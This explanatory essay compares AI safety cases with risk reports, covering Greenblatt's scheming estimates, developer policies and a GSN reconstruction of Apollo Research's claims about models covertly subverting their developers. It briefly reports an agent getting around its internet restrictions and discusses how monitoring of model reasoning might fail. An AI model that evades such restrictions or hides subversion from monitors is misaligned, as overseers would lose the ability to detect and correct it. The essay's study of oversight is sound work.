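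Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has rediscovered their own field's old complaint about "paper safety", which rubber-stamps a decision. In their view, a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of unresolved hazards, and document what they did about each one. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Under the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A company that worked this way would already have much of the material for a risk report.

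Feakins and colleagues also overstate Greenblatt's view when they describe him as saying that safety cases are not useful. He thinks developers should plausibly try to write one and put it in the risk report, where others can criticize it. The two sides therefore mostly agree about what to collect. They differ more over what would happen in a company with no regulator to satisfy. British law, by contrast, requires the operators of offshore oil and gas installations to produce safety cases. Feakins and colleagues are right about how good safety engineers work, but Greenblatt is worried about a developer that can write a bad case and release the model anyway.

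### Could a company make a convincing case in time?

In January 2025, Greenblatt had already argued that frontier developers were unlikely to make "high-assurance" safety cases if AI advanced quickly. He meant something like an argument that a company had less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over its lifetime. If a company built AI better than top human experts within four years, he put its chance of making such a case below 20%.

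One obstacle was theft. The company would have to protect the model's parameters against the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments, and Greenblatt thought no AI company was likely to manage that in the time available. The other obstacle was scheming. He gave about a 15% chance that all the evidence about scheming would turn out to be favorable, and even then he might lower his estimate that the model was scheming only to about 3%. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence or safeguards that reduced the risk about twelvefold. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that control measures couldn't provide even a tenfold reduction without being too burdensome.

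These numbers are one person's judgments, and Greenblatt says estimates of scheming depend heavily on what someone believed before seeing the evidence. A reader who began with much less suspicion would need less from the safeguards. The calculation is also cautious, because it treats any uncontrolled scheming model as a catastrophe. But it helps explain why he wants to publish the evidence even when the argument fails. Evidence that lowers the estimated risk from 20% to 3% is valuable to decision-makers, although it would leave a high-assurance safety case far short of its target.

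Greenblatt also predicted that no company would hold back by itself just because it couldn't make such a case. He thought a relatively responsible company often shouldn't hold back, because it could use its powerful models to reduce the risks from others. If a company would ignore a bad result, a test designed only to support a safety case achieves little when the model fails it. Greenblatt would give priority to tests that could produce clear evidence of danger, which might persuade people outside the company, or tests that show which safety techniques work best.

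OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are some evidence about this prediction. The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, and it paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this came "at a real competitive cost", so at least one developer will accept some delay for the sake of safety. But in both cases OpenAI reacted to evidence that something was wrong, which fits Greenblatt's view that such evidence moves people more than a missing proof of safety does. The pauses were also far shorter than the many years he thought a high-assurance case might require.

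Even Joshua Clymer, who defended safety cases against Habryka's objection, thinks risk reports are currently the better choice for public policy, because safety cases take more work and would restrict AI development more.

### Who has to prove what?

Greenblatt raises the best objection to his own proposal. A safety case requires the developer to show that the model is safe. Suppose nobody knows whether a new model would sabotage its developer's research, because the tests are poor. In a GSN argument, the developer has to leave the goal about sabotage undeveloped, so the top goal lacks adequate support and the developer seems to have a reason to stop. In a risk report, the developer could truthfully describe the same gap in one paragraph out of a hundred pages. A reader might then conclude that there was no strong evidence of danger, which sounds like a reason to continue. The developer also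 chooses which tests to run, so it could avoid finding such evidence.

He accepts that developers should bear the burden of proof, and wants them to say so when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. He disagrees about the politics, because he expects that "the developer's safety case was poor" would not persuade governments or the public to take strong action, and that developers would respond to a demand for safety cases by writing bad ones.

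The burden of proof doesn't have to depend on the type of document, though. OpenAI proposes that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The standards would be shared so that more cautious developers wouldn't fall behind. This rule could apply to a risk report as easily as to a GSN diagram, but someone would have to decide what "sufficient" means. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on how reliably people can monitor the model. Claiming that a model can be monitored reliably is narrower than claiming it is safe, since people may see clearly what it is doing and still be unable to stop it in time.

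Risk reports also have an advantage in timing. In a reply to *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a commenter points out that developers would probably write safety cases for new releases, but could publish risk reports at any time. A regular report could therefore cover harm during training and testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Greenblatt is less definite about when full reporting should start. He suggests AI that makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster as one trigger. In another reply, a commenter asks how anyone would measure this, and worries that companies could use the vagueness to delay their reports for a long time. Greenblatt also considers an earlier trigger, the point where nobody can confidently rule out catastrophic risk, which he thinks all frontier developers have already passed.

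### What developers have adopted

Anthropic made risk reports part of its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. The first report is 104 pages long and covers catastrophic risks one at a time. Its conclusions contribute to release decisions but don't automatically determine them. Anthropic has also published reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which METR reviewed in October 2025 and March 2026. Outside review of this kind is one of the things Greenblatt asked for.

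An argument that starts from the evidence can still be incomplete, because someone has to choose which risks get a section. One response to Anthropic's first report objected that several risks were missing and suggested adding a section called "Risks Not Considered", with a sentence or two explaining each omitted risk. Like an undeveloped goal in GSN, this section would show what the argument leaves out, with the advantage that the author would also have to give a reason.

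In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an aspiration. It says rigorous safety cases are difficult to make because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", which could make one model's hazard list inadequate for the next. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

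Some of the details address Greenblatt's concerns. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, says that a colleague must write a dissent report after the training team finishes its safety case. The colleague looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, the company must carry out a plan to pause every affected run.

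The dissent report is a kind of counter-case that gives at least one person the job of arguing against safety. The vetoes are probably more important. Greenblatt feared the effects of writing a safety case partly because he thought a failed one wouldn't stop anything, whereas here any of several people could stop a training run. But they all work for the company that wants to train the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would ideally give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff too. thezvi is also wary of relying on lists of the remaining risks, and says that even the full set of guidelines wouldn't amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

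By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. It also says the new requirements slow releases. This is evidence that the process has consequences, but a reader would need to see an actual safety case to judge the quality of the arguments.

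### Four claims about subversion, drawn in GSN

OpenAI has also invited outsiders to examine some of the evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026 for work "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months and will then publish two reports. The arrangement is close to Greenblatt's proposal, although thezvi thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

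Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Its plan lists four claims to assess, which correspond to A2 to A5 below. The rest of the structure is a reconstruction of what those claims would need to support a conclusion about safety.

- Goal A1: OpenAI's models will not covertly work against their developers' intentions during internal use. Not in Apollo's list.
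  - Context C1: the model versions and the period that Apollo assessed, with a definition of "subversion".
- Strategy S1, beneath A1: argue from the models' training, their behavior in tests and their record in use.
- Goal A2, beneath S1: Training did not reward subversion. Solutions: the training data; records of changes to the training.
- Goal A3, beneath S1: Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion. Solution: the test results.
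- Goal A4, beneath S1: The models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Solution: the monitoring records.
- Goal A5, beneath both A3 and A4: If a model reasoned about subversion, its reasoning would be detectable. Solution: tests of the monitoring.
- Goal A6, beneath A4: The monitoring covered the relevant use, and people investigated what it flagged. Undeveloped. Not in Apollo's list.
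- Goal A7, beneath S1: The models will behave in future use as they did in the tests and records. Undeveloped. Not in Apollo's list.

A1 is the hardest part to draw, because the plan leaves out what the four claims are meant to establish together. Apollo's question has two halves, which lead to different top goals. An argument that the models won't attempt subversion is about their dispositions and rests mainly on A2, A3 and A4. An argument that no attempt would go undetected is about control and rests mainly on A5 and A6, and what the training rewarded hardly matters to it. Assessors can investigate all four claims without choosing a top goal, but someone who wants to use the results in a safety case has to choose one.

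The claim about detection, A5, comes last of the four in the list, but in the diagram it has to go beneath A3 and A4 because both depend on it. A test that reveals no subversion is evidence for A3 only if the testers could have recognized subversion when it happened, and the same is true of the records for A4. The four claims are therefore not four separate reasons for confidence. If A5 is false, A3 and A4 lose much of their support, and the argument depends mainly on A2. That would leave an "alignment via training" argument, which Balesni and colleagues thought too weak to carry a safety case.

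A6 is necessary because detectable reasoning helps only if it is monitored. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal uses in which models have tools, and most other settings. This supports A6 for recent work, but less so for any period before the monitoring began. A5 covers only the reasoning behind subversion, so the argument would need another goal about detecting the action itself.

A7 is undeveloped for the same reason as the coding agent's G5, but time is also a problem here. OpenAI had prepared and rejected a successor to GPT-6 Astra within a month of Astra's release. Apollo's assessment will take four months, so the models in C1 may have been replaced by the time the reports appear. If so, A4 would still be true of the old models, but A1 would have lost its support.

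Some of what Apollo plans to publish would be hard to include in the diagram. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. In GSN, the circle for "the training data" beneath A2 looks the same whether or not the reader is allowed to see the data.

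What employees tell the assessors raises a similar problem. Apollo can publish a finding based on these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. A careful reader would want to know about the refusal, even though it is neither a solution for A2 nor a clear challenge to it. Apollo will also describe questions it couldn't assess. An undeveloped goal can show that a question is open, but not whether the assessors ran out of time, lacked access or had no method for answering it.

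The diagram is least suited to evidence that nobody has yet connected to a claim. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model has started leaving odd notes in its working files, and nobody knows why. Apollo could describe the notes in a paragraph and say they are unexplained. To add them to the diagram as a challenge, the author would first have to decide which goal they challenge, and might leave them out because they don't clearly challenge any. The author could put them in the accompanying text, but only if someone had collected them before deciding what the argument would be.
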